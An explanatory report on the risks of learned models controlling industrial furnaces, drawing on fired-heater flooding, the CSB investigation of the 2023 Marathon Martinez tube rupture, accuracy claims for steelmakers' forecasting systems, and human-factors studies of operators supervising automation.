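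Fuel can change faster than a model can learn. A gas that is half hydrogen and half methane needs 1.25 volumes of oxygen per volume of fuel, while pure methane needs 2. If the hydrogen suddenly disappears and the volume flow stays the same, a furnace with 15% excess air has only

1.15 × 1.25 / 2 = 0.72

times the air it needs. Baukal, Pappe and colleagues (2020), in *The hazards of fired heater flooding*, list a sudden loss of hydrogen among the causes of a furnace filling with unburnt fuel. Lawrence and colleagues warn that a model built purely from data may not be valid far beyond the conditions it learned from. Adding physical equations can help it extrapolate. But where a learned part merely corrects a physical model, they say, the combination may be no better than the physical model alone once conditions differ drastically.

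Plant logs also contain very few records of dangerous conditions. Logging every 25 seconds produces about 1.26 million records a year. If the furnace were dangerously short of air for half an hour in that year, 72 records would cover it. A model that got all 72 wrong and every other record right would be 99.994% accurate.

The operators' own corrections also distort the log. If a good operator adds air whenever carbon monoxide rises, the log will show high air flow alongside high carbon monoxide, and a model that fits only correlations may learn that air causes carbon monoxide. It will predict well as long as the operators keep behaving that way. Once the model controls the air, that pattern disappears, so a calibration test on the old log doesn't measure how reliable the model's predictions will be.

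An optimiser picks the settings its simulator scores highest, so it tends to pick settings the simulator overrates. Suppose 1,000 combinations of settings all truly give 93% efficiency, and the simulator's error on each is random with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The highest-scoring combination will show about 93.65% on average, and the extra 0.65 points are all error. Even if the simulator is perfectly calibrated, so that its 95% ranges contain the true efficiency for about 950 of the combinations, the highest-scoring one will usually be among the 50 or so that its ranges miss. DeepThermal addresses this problem with filters that steer training away from unreliable parts of its simulator.

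Older software does this too. Dabholkar describes conventional multivariable controllers in which two controls affect part of the plant only through one shared quantity, such as the feed rate. If the model's figures for the two controls are slightly inconsistent, the controller finds a combination of moves that seems to bring a benefit with no drawback. Quite a few optimisation engineers reply "that is why we have optimizer!" when he asks them to explain a solution.

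### When more fuel gives less heat

The most dangerous of these errors involves a reversal in the effect of adding fuel. More fuel normally produces more heat, but once there is no spare air to burn it, adding fuel reduces the heat.

Burning one mole of methane completely releases 802 kJ. Burning it only as far as carbon monoxide and water releases 519 kJ, but uses three-quarters as much oxygen. Hold the air fixed at exactly what 100 units of fuel need, and suppose that any shortage of oxygen turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide:

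| Fuel | Heat released | Effect of the last 10 units of fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | +10 |
| 100 | 100 | +10 |
| 110 | 96 | −4 |
| 120 | 92 | −4 |

In a real furnace some of the extra fuel doesn't burn at all, so the numbers vary, but the extra fuel still adds no heat and has to be warmed up.

A model trained on normal operation has data only from the top two rows. Suppose the wind drops and less air enters, leaving the furnace with 105 units of fuel but only enough air to burn 100. The heat falls to 98. The model has learned that a unit of fuel gives a unit of heat, so it adds 2 units to make up the shortfall, but the heat drops to 97. It then adds 3 more and the heat drops to 96, so its next correction is larger still.

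The uncertainty methods may not help. A falling temperature is one of the most common events in the log, and the usual response to it has nearly always worked. All five networks in an ensemble have learned the same rule, so they agree. The conformal range is based on normal days, so it may not hold on an abnormal one. A novelty detector might react to oxygen near zero, unless an air leak is keeping the stack oxygen reading at 3%.

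An ordinary temperature controller makes the same mistake. Refinery engineers call the result flooding or bogging. *Fired Heater Flooding* (Baukal, Basquez and colleagues, 2017) quotes American Petroleum Institute guidance that the cycle can end with the burners going out, and that unburnt fuel can cause afterburning before then. The learned model is therefore no worse than the controller it replaces, provided it doesn't also run the furnace closer to flooding to save fuel.

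Cross-limiting normally breaks the cycle by holding back the fuel until the measured air flow rises. But Dabholkar points out that in furnaces without a fan pushing air in, the pressure drop is too small to measure air flow directly, so cross-limiting is impossible. Where it is used, it relies on a fuel-to-air ratio that may be out of date if the fuel has changed.

The obvious remedy for a flooded furnace is to add air, but adding it suddenly can cause an explosion. The furnace is full of carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel, often hot enough to ignite on contact with oxygen, and quickly opening a damper supplies oxygen to all of it within moments. In 1980 Lieberman accidentally closed the air inlet on an incinerator in Texas City, saw the temperature dropping and quickly reopened the inlet, causing a blast that knocked him off his feet.

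In a flooded furnace, the safe order is to cut the fuel before increasing the air, the reverse of what most people would try. Lieberman advises switching the fuel to manual and reducing it until the outlet temperature starts to drop. Reducing the fuel produces more heat at first, so a drop means that the furnace has passed its peak heat and has enough air again. Operators should increase the air only after that drop. Baukal and colleagues also tell inside operators to cut the fuel slowly, and everyone to leave the dampers alone.

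Engineers disagree about how bad these explosions are. Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, considers the risk overstated. Fuel and air can burn only as fast as they mix, so in the Kenexis author's experience the result is closer to a flash fire, which damages dampers and injures nobody. Lieberman writes that such explosions have killed people, and Baukal and colleagues describe one that blew open a heater wall. The Kenexis account draws on a handful of cases among the author's customers. It is good evidence that many of these explosions are minor, but it does little to show that a severe one won't happen.

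Low oxygen ordinarily calls for more air, but in a heater flooded with excess fuel it calls for less fuel. A model that has learned the ordinary response well will be confident in it. Training the model to copy operators may not help either, because they can miss the condition too. Jimenez Mogrezutt (2017) reports in *Fired Heaters Hazards of Operating With Fuel-Rich Firebox* that when a heater flooded at the Bahrain Petroleum Company in 2016, the staff didn't recognise the condition and couldn't bring it under control, but avoided an explosion by tripping the heater by hand.

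### Over 90% accuracy, two hours ahead

The best-known recent accuracy figure for a furnace comes from a press release by Nanjing Iron & Steel (NISCO) and Huawei, dated 26 October 2026 and published in LiveNews.co.nz's *From Expertise to Intelligence* (2026). According to the release, a set of models called YuanYe lets operators at NISCO's blast furnaces, which make molten iron from ore and coke, forecast temperatures and spot problems two hours ahead with over 90% accuracy.

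In an earlier report, from June, *Nanjing Daily* (2026) gave the 90% as the accuracy of forecasting only the temperature *trend* within two hours, and Xinhua (2026) repeated that in July. Forecasting whether a furnace will get hotter or cooler is easier than forecasting its temperature. The Xinhua reporter also saw that when readings are abnormal, the system at the company's operations centre raises a warning and guides people in what to do, so at least there, a person still acts.

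The figure leaves a good deal unsaid:

- what counts as a correct forecast, such as within 5°C, within 20°C or merely in the right direction
- what a simple rule would score, since a program that always forecast "no change" would reach 90% if the trend was steady nine times out of ten
- whether the 90% applies at two hours or is an average that includes much easier forecasts, a question that Automation World's *NISCO And Huawei Scale Industrial AI For Predictive Maintenance* (2026) makes harder to settle by writing "up to two hours ahead"
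- how large the errors are, and whether the model misses more drops than rises
- how many real problems it identified in time, and how many false warnings it gave
- whether the test included new ores, faulty sensors and restarts
- how the company scores a forecast that operators acted on, because a correct warning of a drop will look wrong if they prevent the drop
- whether the model states a confidence for each forecast, and whether that confidence is calibrated

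The most important error for safety is failing to predict a problem in time. If the furnace is heading for serious trouble 1% of the time, a model could miss every case and still be 99% accurate.

The same press release is more precise about steel rolling, giving a thickness tolerance of ±0.2 mm and reporting that the hit rate for rolling force rose from 88% to 98%. *A novel intelligent optimization and guidance method for blast furnace* also states its tolerance, reporting that 86.7% of its forecasts of iron output were within 10 tonnes.

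Shanghai Jiao Tong University reports a similar figure for Baosteel, another Chinese steelmaker, where two-hour temperature forecasts are over 90% accurate, up from 70% in early 2024. The university gives a starting point for comparison, but still not how close a forecast must be to count as accurate. Huawei also claims 90% accuracy at Baowu, Baosteel's parent group, for key indicators such as furnace temperature.

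The forecasts are probably useful. *Nanjing Daily* reports that the share of top-grade iron at NISCO rose from 80% to 99%, which would be hard to achieve with worthless predictions, although the company changed other things in the same period. But this improvement is only evidence about ordinary days, so it doesn't justify letting the model act unsupervised whenever it is confident.

### Small moves and frequent feedback

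Advocates of closed-loop control can fairly say that these requirements are too strict. A controller doesn't need to be right every minute if its moves are small and its mistakes soon become apparent. Suppose the model can change the airflow by at most 5% from the value the conventional control calculates. A furnace with 15% excess air would then still have about 9% more air than it needs, so none of the 274 wrong moves could by itself leave the fire short of air, whatever the model's confidence.

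Control engineers have long relied on feedback to make up for simple models. Dabholkar began his career doubting that anyone could control a furnace without solving its detailed equations, but found that simple local models work well over the whole range when they get continuous feedback. In *Unipetrol Enhances Operational Stability with Advanced Combustion Control*, Finnan describes Czech furnaces that run close to the point where carbon monoxide starts to appear. Cross-limiting and an override on the carbon monoxide reading correct the mixture when something disturbs it. Finnan works for Yokogawa, which sells the system, and doesn't say how often the override has acted. Dabholkar is warier and would never let an optimiser control the level of unburnt gas directly, which he calls playing with safety to save a few bucks. The two views are compatible if carbon monoxide serves only as a signal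 to back off, not as a target for the optimiser.

The defence works for many errors, perhaps most, but it depends on several conditions. The limit must be measured from a fixed point. If the model may cut the air by 0.5% from its current level each time, 28 cuts in a row use up the whole 15% margin in less than half an hour. The fixed point must also be right. In the example where hydrogen disappeared from the fuel, the conventional calculation already supplied far too little air before the model did anything. Feedback must come from an accurate sensor and arrive before the next few moves, which is harder with wet waste than with gas.

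Flooding defeats the defence in another way, because the feedback is prompt and accurate but the model misinterprets it. After a near miss at an ExxonMobil joint venture, where black smoke came from the stack and the mixture was too rich to explode, Dabholkar's team added an override that puts the furnace in a safe condition when oxygen gets very low. This kind of override doesn't depend on the temperature or the model's confidence, but it does need an oxygen reading from close to the fire, where air leaks can't raise the reading.

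A confidence threshold also has some value in a plant with such limits and overrides, because low confidence is an easy and often valid reason to call the operator. High confidence is much weaker evidence that all is well, and a high percentage on the screen may lead the operator to check less. Any rule for handing over control therefore needs triggers that don't come from the model, such as a carbon monoxide reading from a separate analyser, or an outlet temperature that falls while fuel flow rises.

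## Whether operators can see a dangerous furnace in time

An independent warning helps only if it reaches somebody who understands it while there is still time to act. At Marathon's renewable diesel plant in Martinez, California, on 19 November 2023, operators had almost an hour of alarms and could have shut the heater down from the control room, but a tube burst and a man was severely burned. No AI was involved, but the accident shows what supervising a furnace demands of people, and an operator supervising an AI model on that heater would have had the same screens.

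*Fired Heater Tube Rupture and Fire at Marathon Martinez Renewables Facility* (2025) gives a detailed account of that night. The report is from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate plants.

### A way around the heater

The plant makes diesel from fats and vegetable oils by reacting them with hydrogen. A fired heater warms some of the diesel and hydrogen on the way to the reactor. The mixture flows through metal tubes, and 11 burners in the floor heat the tubes from outside. The lower tubes, in the radiant section, face the flames. Flue gas rising toward the stack heats the upper tubes, in the convection section.

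The flow inside a tube also cools it, so Marathon had fitted a safety instrumented system to cut off the burners' fuel if flow to the heater fell too low. The tubes normally ran at up to 780°F (416°C). Their design limit was 1,120°F (604°C), above which they might not hold the pressure inside.

Piping used only for start-up joined the feed line between the flow meters and the heater. It had two hand-operated valves, which the CSB calls A and B, but only A had a purpose. The start-up procedure mentioned only one valve, using a nickname that was on the field labels of both, and staff disagreed about which one it meant. Somebody opened Valve B sometime in early November, and it stayed open. The control room screens didn't show the position of either valve.

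This did no harm while the unit warmed up on hydrogen alone. Once diesel was flowing, though, the start-up piping offered an easier path than the heater's tubes, so diesel ran backwards through Valve B and around the heater. The safety system's flow meter was upstream of this diversion, so it kept showing adequate flow. The meter on the start-up piping couldn't measure backward flow, so it showed zero, the reading everyone expected.

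The diversion first happened on 11 November, eight days before the accident. Tube temperatures in the convection section set off alarms at 790°F (421°C) and reached about 900°F (482°C). Operations staff asked for an infrared scan to check the readings, but the supervisor who volunteered misunderstood and scanned the outside of the heater. He reported temperatures 300 to 400°F lower than those on the screens. The board operator concluded that the screens could be reading 300°F too high, and technical staff later decided that the sensors might have failed. A fire elsewhere in the unit shut it down that day, and nobody looked into the tube temperatures again.

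When the unit restarted on 15 November, nobody checked all the valves. Two days later, staff put cover plates over the air inlets of six idle burners to reduce emissions of nitrogen oxides.

### From 10:25 p.m. to 12:21 a.m.

At about 10:25 p.m. on 18 November, a board operator switched the diesel to its normal route and radioed a field operator to close Valve A. The field operator, who had only learned of the start-up piping on that shift, found the valve by its label and closed it. Nobody mentioned Valve B, and most of the diesel again bypassed the heater.

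At about 10:45 the safety system detected a lost flame and correctly shut the heater down. Field operators relit it at about 11:15, using four burners. Two still had cover plates over their air inlets. The operators couldn't see the plates from where they stood, and the procedure didn't mention them. The CSB thinks unburnt fuel from the blocked burners caused afterburning near the convection tubes. This added heat to the tubes while there was too little diesel inside them.

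The first high-temperature alarms came at about 11:30, when the convection tubes passed 790°F. The board operators raised the diesel flow to cool the tubes, but the extra diesel also went through Valve B. The operators then drew more air into the heater and lowered the temperature of its feed. By 11:45, tubes in both sections had passed 1,100°F (593°C).

At 12:20 a.m., 9 of the 13 temperature indicators inside the heater were in alarm, and two tubes were above 1,700°F (927°C). The highest reading was 1,710°F, nearly 600°F above the design limit. By then, staff had asked field operators to turn off some of the burners, which meant closing valves right beside the heater. One field operator closed the valve for one burner and then, at the board operator's request, the valve for a second.

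At 12:21 a convection tube burst and released diesel and hydrogen, which caught fire and engulfed him. He suffered third-degree burns to more than 80% of his body and spent over six months in critical condition. The board operators started an emergency shutdown within a minute. But the fire had damaged the heater's fuel shut-off valve, which stayed open, so somebody had to close the main fuel supply to the unit instead. The damage came to about $350 million.

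### What the operators could not see

Control engineers call a system observable if they can work out its internal state from its measurements. Supervision needs something more practical. For each dangerous condition, some reading has to change, and that reading has to reach the person who is supposed to act. At Martinez, several didn't:

| Condition | What the control room showed | What would have revealed it |
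|---|---|---|
| Diesel going around the heater | adequate flow to the heater, zero flow in the start-up piping | a position indicator on Valve B, or a meter that could read backward flow |
| Two burners short of air | no sign of low oxygen, and low carbon monoxide in the stack | a reading of unburnt gas from the top of the radiant section |
| Flames on three of the four burners | nothing | a flame detector on each burner in use |

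The second row is the most awkward for anyone who hopes to supervise combustion by watching oxygen. Suppose that two burners get 1.8 times the air they need and two get 0.6 times. The average is 1.2, so the heater as a whole has plenty. The well-supplied burners leave 1.6 units of air unused out of the 4.8 supplied, and the unburnt fuel has not yet consumed any of it:

oxygen before afterburning = 20.9 × 1.6 / 4.8 ≈ 7%

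The leftover fuel then needs 0.8 units of air to finish burning among the convection tubes:

oxygen after afterburning = 20.9 × 0.8 / 4.8 ≈ 3.5%

Neither reading looks dangerous. An optimiser with a 3% oxygen target might respond to the first by cutting the air. Marathon's heater had an automatic override that cut the fuel if oxygen fell to 2%, but oxygen never fell that low.

Carbon monoxide readings from the stack did not help operators see the problem either. They stayed below 400 ppm for most of the shift, probably because the fuel finished burning before reaching the stack. A separate carbon monoxide analyser is a good check on a model only if it samples the gas before afterburning can hide the problem. The heater had an analyser for unburnt gas in the right place, but its readings appeared only on a panel beside the heater and were not recorded. In 2021, Marathon had identified the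 need to send these readings to the control room but postponed the work.

The diverted flow was not completely hidden. The board operators and a process engineer noticed that the heater's outlet was getting hotter while the reactor inlet was not. Suppose that only 20% of the diesel passes through the heater and comes out 200°F hotter. Once it has mixed with the other 80%, the whole stream is only 40°F hotter. Read the other way round, the two temperatures give an estimate of the missing flow:

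share passing through the heater = rise after mixing / rise in the heater = 40 / 200 = 20%

The real calculation would be more complicated, because other streams and heat exchangers affect the temperature at the reactor. But LyondellBasell has put the principle into practice. After flow bypassed a heater, the company set an alarm on the difference between the temperatures at the individual tube outlets and the temperature of the combined stream.

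This is a fair argument for using more software. A program can compare dozens of temperatures every second and doesn't get distracted by a radio call. But a learned model, unlike a heat-balance equation, needs records of normal running to learn from. It might have struggled at Martinez, where the unit was starting up for the first time in its new form and had no such records.

Software that relies on a misplaced sensor can also make matters worse. In 2018, flow bypassed a heater at Marathon's Detroit refinery in much the same way. The temperature controller measured downstream of where the cooler, bypassed liquid rejoined the stream. The reading was too low, so the controller fired the heater harder. A learned controller with the same sensor and target would probably have done the same.

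Marathon's engineers had tried to learn from Detroit. In 2019 the Martinez plant surveyed 41 heaters and found bypasses on 14, but missed the one on this heater because nobody thought of the start-up piping as a bypass. In 2022 hazard reviewers considered someone opening one of its valves by mistake, but assumed that this would send more material to the heater. Operators have only the sensors that designers thought to install, so they can miss the same hazards the designers missed.

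### What they saw but had no limit for

The screens showed accurate tube temperatures, but operators had no temperature limit at which they had to stop investigating and shut the heater down.

Marathon used two kinds of limit. When a reading passed a "normal operating limit", operators were to troubleshoot and bring it back within the limit. When it reached a "not-to-exceed limit", they were to stop troubleshooting and take a prescribed action at once. Tube metal temperatures had only a normal operating limit. Marathon's procedure for high tube temperatures told operators to adjust the flow, increase the air, and adjust or shut off burners, and they did so until the tube burst. Staff told the CSB that they carried on because no alarm for a not-to-exceed limit had gone off.

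Even the normal limit for the radiant tubes was too high. It was 1,100°F, only 20°F below the design limit. By the CSB's reading of Marathon's standards, it should have been 880°F (471°C).

The heater had one not-to-exceed temperature limit, which applied to the diesel leaving the tubes, not to the metal. The limit was 1,100°F, which the diesel never reached. After the accident Marathon lowered it to 850°F (454°C). The CSB calculates that the new alarm would have sounded less than two minutes before the rupture, although the plant allows operators five minutes to respond. A limit on the metal at its design temperature would have given them roughly half an hour.

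More alarms would not necessarily have helped. At Detroit, the board operator missed the importance of alarms for several high tube temperatures because they appeared among many others, with a low priority and, in one case, the wrong description. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that operators at a BP refinery had more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before a fatal fire in September 2022, or about one every 12 seconds. The CSB found that the number of alarms delayed their response to the critical ones. Adding a model's warnings to an already crowded alarm screen may make operators slower to see danger.

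### What they could have done

The board operators could have shut off the fuel to every burner from the control room at any time before the rupture. They had 51 minutes to do so after the first alarms of the night, and about 36 after the radiant tubes passed 1,100°F. The safety engineers are right that people react too slowly to a lost flame, but that doesn't explain this accident.

It is easy to judge them too harshly in hindsight. A shutdown would have been the heater's third in eight days, the botched scan had given them reason to distrust the readings, and they were following the written procedure. But none of this required a field operator at the burners, and shutting down remotely would have been safer even if they had no idea what was wrong. Perhaps the most useful lesson for supervising AI is that an operator who can't explain a furnace's behaviour may still be able to make it safe,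 provided that the plant accepts not understanding the problem as a good enough reason to shut down.

Other furnaces allow much less time. The CSB's *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026) describes an explosion in Monaca, Pennsylvania, on 4 June 2025 that caused an estimated $95 million in damage. An engineer who had never done the task before opened two valves at once, and flammable gas flowed back into a furnace with lit pilot flames. The gas ignited about six minutes later, according to WPXI's *Federal investigators release final report on explosion, fire at Shell Polymers Monaca* (2026). That was enough time to close a valve, but hardly enough to discover that someone had opened the wrong one. Shell had relied on 11 procedures to prevent such an accident, although the furnace's designer had supplied automatic controls that could have prevented it.

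### What the CSB recommended

In one of its eight recommendations after Martinez, the CSB recommended that the plant install equipment that detects and prevents afterburning and that operators can monitor from the control room. This addresses the blocked burners, whose effects the oxygen and stack readings had masked.

Two other recommendations address the missing limit. Marathon should set alarms on tube metal temperature across the company, with a prescribed response to each, and then apply them to this heater. Each response must specify when to stop troubleshooting and when to move people away. Without those details, an instruction to "take action" might have sent someone to the burners even sooner.

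The CSB asked Marathon to address the diverted flow by changing its company standard for heaters whose piping branches after the flow meter. Such heaters need some proof that the flow is reaching them, for example from valve position indicators or interlocks on the branches. The same recommendation would extend protection against afterburning to Marathon's other heaters. Marathon removed Valve B at Martinez, which is better than adding an indicator.

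The plant should also check its valves before every start-up, including a restart after an unplanned shutdown, and let only trained operators move them. Employees had told the CSB that managers were opening valves themselves, sometimes without telling the operators, and a board operator who isn't told about such changes can't keep an accurate picture of the plant. Two further recommendations are to review how far the plant falls short of Marathon's own standards and to have the parent company confirm the results.

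In its last recommendation, the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API) to set requirements for detecting afterburning, confirming flow and responding to hot tubes. API's guide to heater instruments said plants "may" monitor flames and unburnt gas. API had already decided in 2024 to split the guide into nine standards, many with mandatory rules, and its *Standards Plan* lists the first of them.

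Even with better instruments, operators need to know how to interpret them. At the time of the fire, many of Martinez's field operators had about six months' experience there, and Marathon has since added a two-day course on heater safety. In November 2026, Gross (2026) reported in *California Refinery That Locked Out Workers Fined for Safety Violations* that the state had fined the plant for not properly training everyone who replaced its locked-out workers.

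### The remedy, and who can claim it

On 25 July 2025 the CSB accepted Marathon's measures against afterburning. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) describes a safeguard that continuously measures oxygen, carbon monoxide and methane inside the heater. As part of the heater's control system, it automatically adjusts conditions to prevent afterburning. It also shows operators the readings in the control room and sounds alarms at set levels. Measuring methane as well is useful because methane is unburnt fuel, so a high reading can reveal a lost flame even at a burner with no detector.

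The benefit of this arrangement comes mainly from measuring the right gases in the right place, so a plant could get much of it with conventional control. Supporters of closed-loop AI can point out that they favor this arrangement and that the CSB was satisfied with it, but the summary doesn't mention a learned model.

The display and the alarms support the view that the operator should decide. So does the CSB's conclusion that better information could have let the board operators restore safe operation and prevent the accident. The accepted remedy fits this view less well, because it acts without waiting for the operator.

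The safeguard also supports the safety engineers' case, since it works even if no one in the control room is watching. But under their rule on independent layers, it doesn't count as separate protection while it is part of the control system. Marathon told the CSB before the March 2025 report that it planned to connect the analyser to the safety instrumented system, so that high readings would shut the heater down. The July summary mentions only the control system. Martinez is also a problem for these engineers, because the low-flow trip was the kind of protection they recommend, and it monitored flow in the wrong stretch of pipe.

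The remedy alone would not have prevented the diverted flow. Messer (2025), in *Board Action Report*, records that on the same day the CSB left all six other recommendations to Marathon open, including the limits on tube temperature, though it judged the company's plan and timetable acceptable. At that point the heater could correct its own combustion, but the new rule on when to stop troubleshooting and move people away was not yet in place.

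### A fan failure that nobody noticed

A sensor in the right place also gives no protection if it has been bypassed. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, describes a boiler explosion at an unnamed client's plant in *Minimizing Boiler Control System Risks* (2019). It found that the switch meant to ensure minimum airflow had been bypassed for more than ten years. When the fan and damper system failed, the boiler didn't shut down, and neither the operator nor the control system detected what was happening.

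Exponent sells this kind of investigation and gives few details, so it is impossible to say how long the operator had or what else was on the screen. Still, the account shows why a quiet decade is poor evidence that a safeguard works. If a fan fails on average once in 20 years, the chance of no failure in ten years is

e^(−10/20) ≈ 61%

Most plants with a bypassed switch would therefore get through the decade without discovering the bypass. The operator's screen would look the same as at a plant with a working switch. Operators could tell the difference only from a test or a display that lists every bypassed safeguard.

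Likewise, an operator supervising a model needs to see the state of any trip they believe will catch the model's worst errors. At Martinez, the automatic shutdown linked to the flame detectors was also bypassed when the crew relit the heater.

### Why accident records may miss AI

A learned combustion controller could contribute to an accident without appearing in any public record. US plants must report an accidental release to the CSB only if it causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. If a model gives a furnace too little air and a trip stops the fire in time, the plant doesn't have to report it under this rule. The Detroit incident damaged a heater without bursting a tube, and its details are public largely because the CSB reprinted Marathon's internal notice. Many of the best-documented AI-controlled furnaces are in Japan and Germany, where the CSB has no role.

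Investigators can also miss a model's role in an accident. At Martinez, the CSB could not review the unburnt-gas readings because nobody had recorded them. If a plant doesn't keep its model's corrections and the data behind them, investigators may find that the furnace was short of air without learning why. Slow damage is even harder to trace, because a tube that a model has run slightly too hot for months may burst while the model is off.

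As with the incinerator trials, a short clean record would prove little. The CSB received reports of at least eight heater tube ruptures between March 2020 and the end of 2024, and cites an estimate of 3,000 heaters at US refineries. That gives roughly one reported rupture per 1,800 heater-years, or fewer, since some of the eight happened at chemical plants. If AI ran 50 similar heaters for two years and made ruptures ten times as likely, the expected number would be

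10 × 100 / 1,800 ≈ 0.56

and the chance of seeing none at all would still be about 57%.

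## Whether operators stay able to catch errors and take over

The board operators at Martinez were running the heater themselves and already dealing with the high temperatures when the tube burst. An operator supervising a reliable model may have had little to do for weeks before something goes wrong, and must then notice the problem, work out what the furnace is doing and bring it under control. Psychologists have tested how well people do this after a period of automated control, mostly in simulated flying and navigation tasks. More recently, engineers have tested AI advice in a simulated chemical control room.

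### How a takeover fails

An operator who checks less because the model has usually been right may not notice an error at all (automation complacency). An operator who does notice may have lost track of what the plant is doing and what it will do next (loss of situation awareness), and so diagnose the fault slowly or wrongly. An operator who knows what the furnace needs may still be too out of practice to control it smoothly.

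The chance of a successful takeover is the product of three probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded:

P(notices) × P(understands in time) × P(acts correctly)

If the probability of success at each step is 0.9, the product is only 0.73. The earlier example of independent protection layers assumed an operator who fails 1 time in 10, which would require about 0.965 at every step. The product also can't exceed the probability at the weakest step, so an operator who notices half of the model's dangerous errors can correct at most half of them, however skilled they are at the other steps.

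Which step matters most depends on the furnace. Where tripping the fuel makes the plant safe, as it usually does on a gas boiler, the operator doesn't need a full diagnosis or skilled manual control, so complacency is the main worry. Understanding and skill matter much more in an incinerator, which keeps burning after a trip, and in a flooded heater, where the obvious remedy is dangerous.

### Complacency

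In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions for some participants, either high or low, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

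After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. The constant group included people whose automation had low reliability throughout, so a poor record was apparently not enough to keep them checking. People in this group seem to have formed an opinion of the automation and stopped updating it.

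When participants only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. So they were able to monitor, but when they also had manual tasks, they gave those their attention. An operator who looks after several incinerator units, or who works a shift alone, is in the same position as the participants who had to steer. An operator with no other tasks might do better, but half an hour of good monitoring in a laboratory doesn't prove that anyone can keep it up for twelve hours.

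Putting the automated task in the centre of the screen doesn't solve the problem. In a later version of the experiment, 12 people still monitored the task poorly when the automation caught a constant 87.5% of malfunctions, but not when its reliability alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%.

Complacency is partly a reasonable decision about how to spend time. Suppose that checking one of the model's moves takes two minutes. If one move in eight is wrong, as with automation that is 87.5% reliable, the operator finds an error every 16 minutes of checking on average. If one in 1,000 is wrong, finding an error takes more than 33 hours on average, even for an operator who never overlooks anything. An operator with other work will stop checking long before that. But experience of how rare errors are doesn't show the operator how much damage a missed one would do.

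A supervisor is in almost the worst position to notice errors when a furnace model has worked steadily for months and then starts making them without warning because the plant has switched to an unfamiliar fuel. Even so, nobody should make a model less reliable to keep its supervisor alert.

### Losing track of the plant

Operators need more than attention to catch errors and take over. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored knowledge. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much control they had kept while it was working affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. People who work out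 a decision themselves gain an understanding of the situation that they don't get from watching a program make it.

They also list changes in feedback among the possible causes. An operator who opens a furnace damper by hand learns how quickly the oxygen responds that day, and perhaps that the damper is sticking. If the model makes the same move, an operator watching it may see only that oxygen is still at 3%.

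Researchers have therefore looked for arrangements between manual control and full automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined several in a simulated control task, as a way to keep the operator involved. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments that varied how much the automation did. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload while it worked, but it also reduced situation awareness, and performance was worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions.

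Software that ranks alarms or estimates the temperature inside a kiln is on the safer side of that boundary, but software that recommends 30 damper positions is past it, even though a person approves each change. This weakens the case for advisory mode, although approving a move probably still keeps people more involved than watching the software make it.

### How much practice is left

Bainbridge argued that manual skill fades without use. Experiments that last an afternoon can't test this, because the loss would take months or years. A good field study would measure how well operators run a furnace by hand before the plant installs a model and again a few years later. Operators would get full warning before each test, so that inattention doesn't affect the result. None of the companies that sell closed-loop furnace models appears to have published such a study.

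Their own figures do show how much practice disappears. At Suginami, operators made 8.3 manual corrections a day under conventional control in autumn 2019 and 0.4 a day in the first period with AI. With three shifts a day and one operator making all the corrections on each, somebody who works 200 shifts a year would go from

8.3 / 3 × 200 ≈ 550 corrections a year

to

0.4 / 3 × 200 ≈ 27

The 27 are probably not typical ones either, but the odd cases that the model couldn't handle.

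Nobody knows how much skill 27 corrections a year would preserve. Much depends on what the operator did before. The operator of a steady gas boiler loses little practice to a learned optimiser, but a waste incinerator operator can lose the core of the job. There is therefore most reason to expect skill loss at waste incinerators, where closed-loop AI has gone furthest.

### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

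Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, come closest to testing an AI that advises furnace operators. They put 47 students in a simulated control room for a plant that makes formaldehyde by partly burning methanol in air. One group had alarms and on-screen procedures, while the other had the same screens plus a box with AI suggestions.

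The AI first works out which fault best explains the readings. If the automatic controller is on but the nitrogen flow is too low, for example, it infers that the controller has failed. It then scores each possible action *a* by its expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ U(*a*, *h*) × P(*h* | readings)

Here *h* is a possible state of the plant, P is how likely that state is and U is how good the result would be. The program recommends the action with the highest score, usually with a range for the setting, such as 4 to 7 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning, proposes an exact value such as 5.6. The screen shows the exact value only if it falls within the range.

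Each participant faced three faults in runs of 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the pressure control on a methanol tank failed and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. The hardest was a cooling fault that set off a flood of alarms. Nobody could repair it from the control room, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until a field operator fixed it.

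People with the AI acted sooner. In the tank pressure fault, they switched the nitrogen valve to manual after an average of 107 seconds, compared with 276 seconds for people without the AI. In the nitrogen supply fault, the averages were 63 and 267 seconds. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in the cooling fault (117 seconds compared with 190) was not.

It is less clear whether the plant ended up in a better state with AI. Abbas and colleagues found almost the same consequences, such as shutdowns and overheating, in the groups with and without AI. They report higher overall performance for the group without AI in their results section, but for the group with AI in their discussion. In the 2025 journal version, they conclude that the AI group performed better overall. But the overall performance score depends mostly on recovery time, so this largely repeats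 the finding about speed.

Participants with AI rated their workload slightly lower, but only frustration, one of the six parts of the standard questionnaire, differed significantly.

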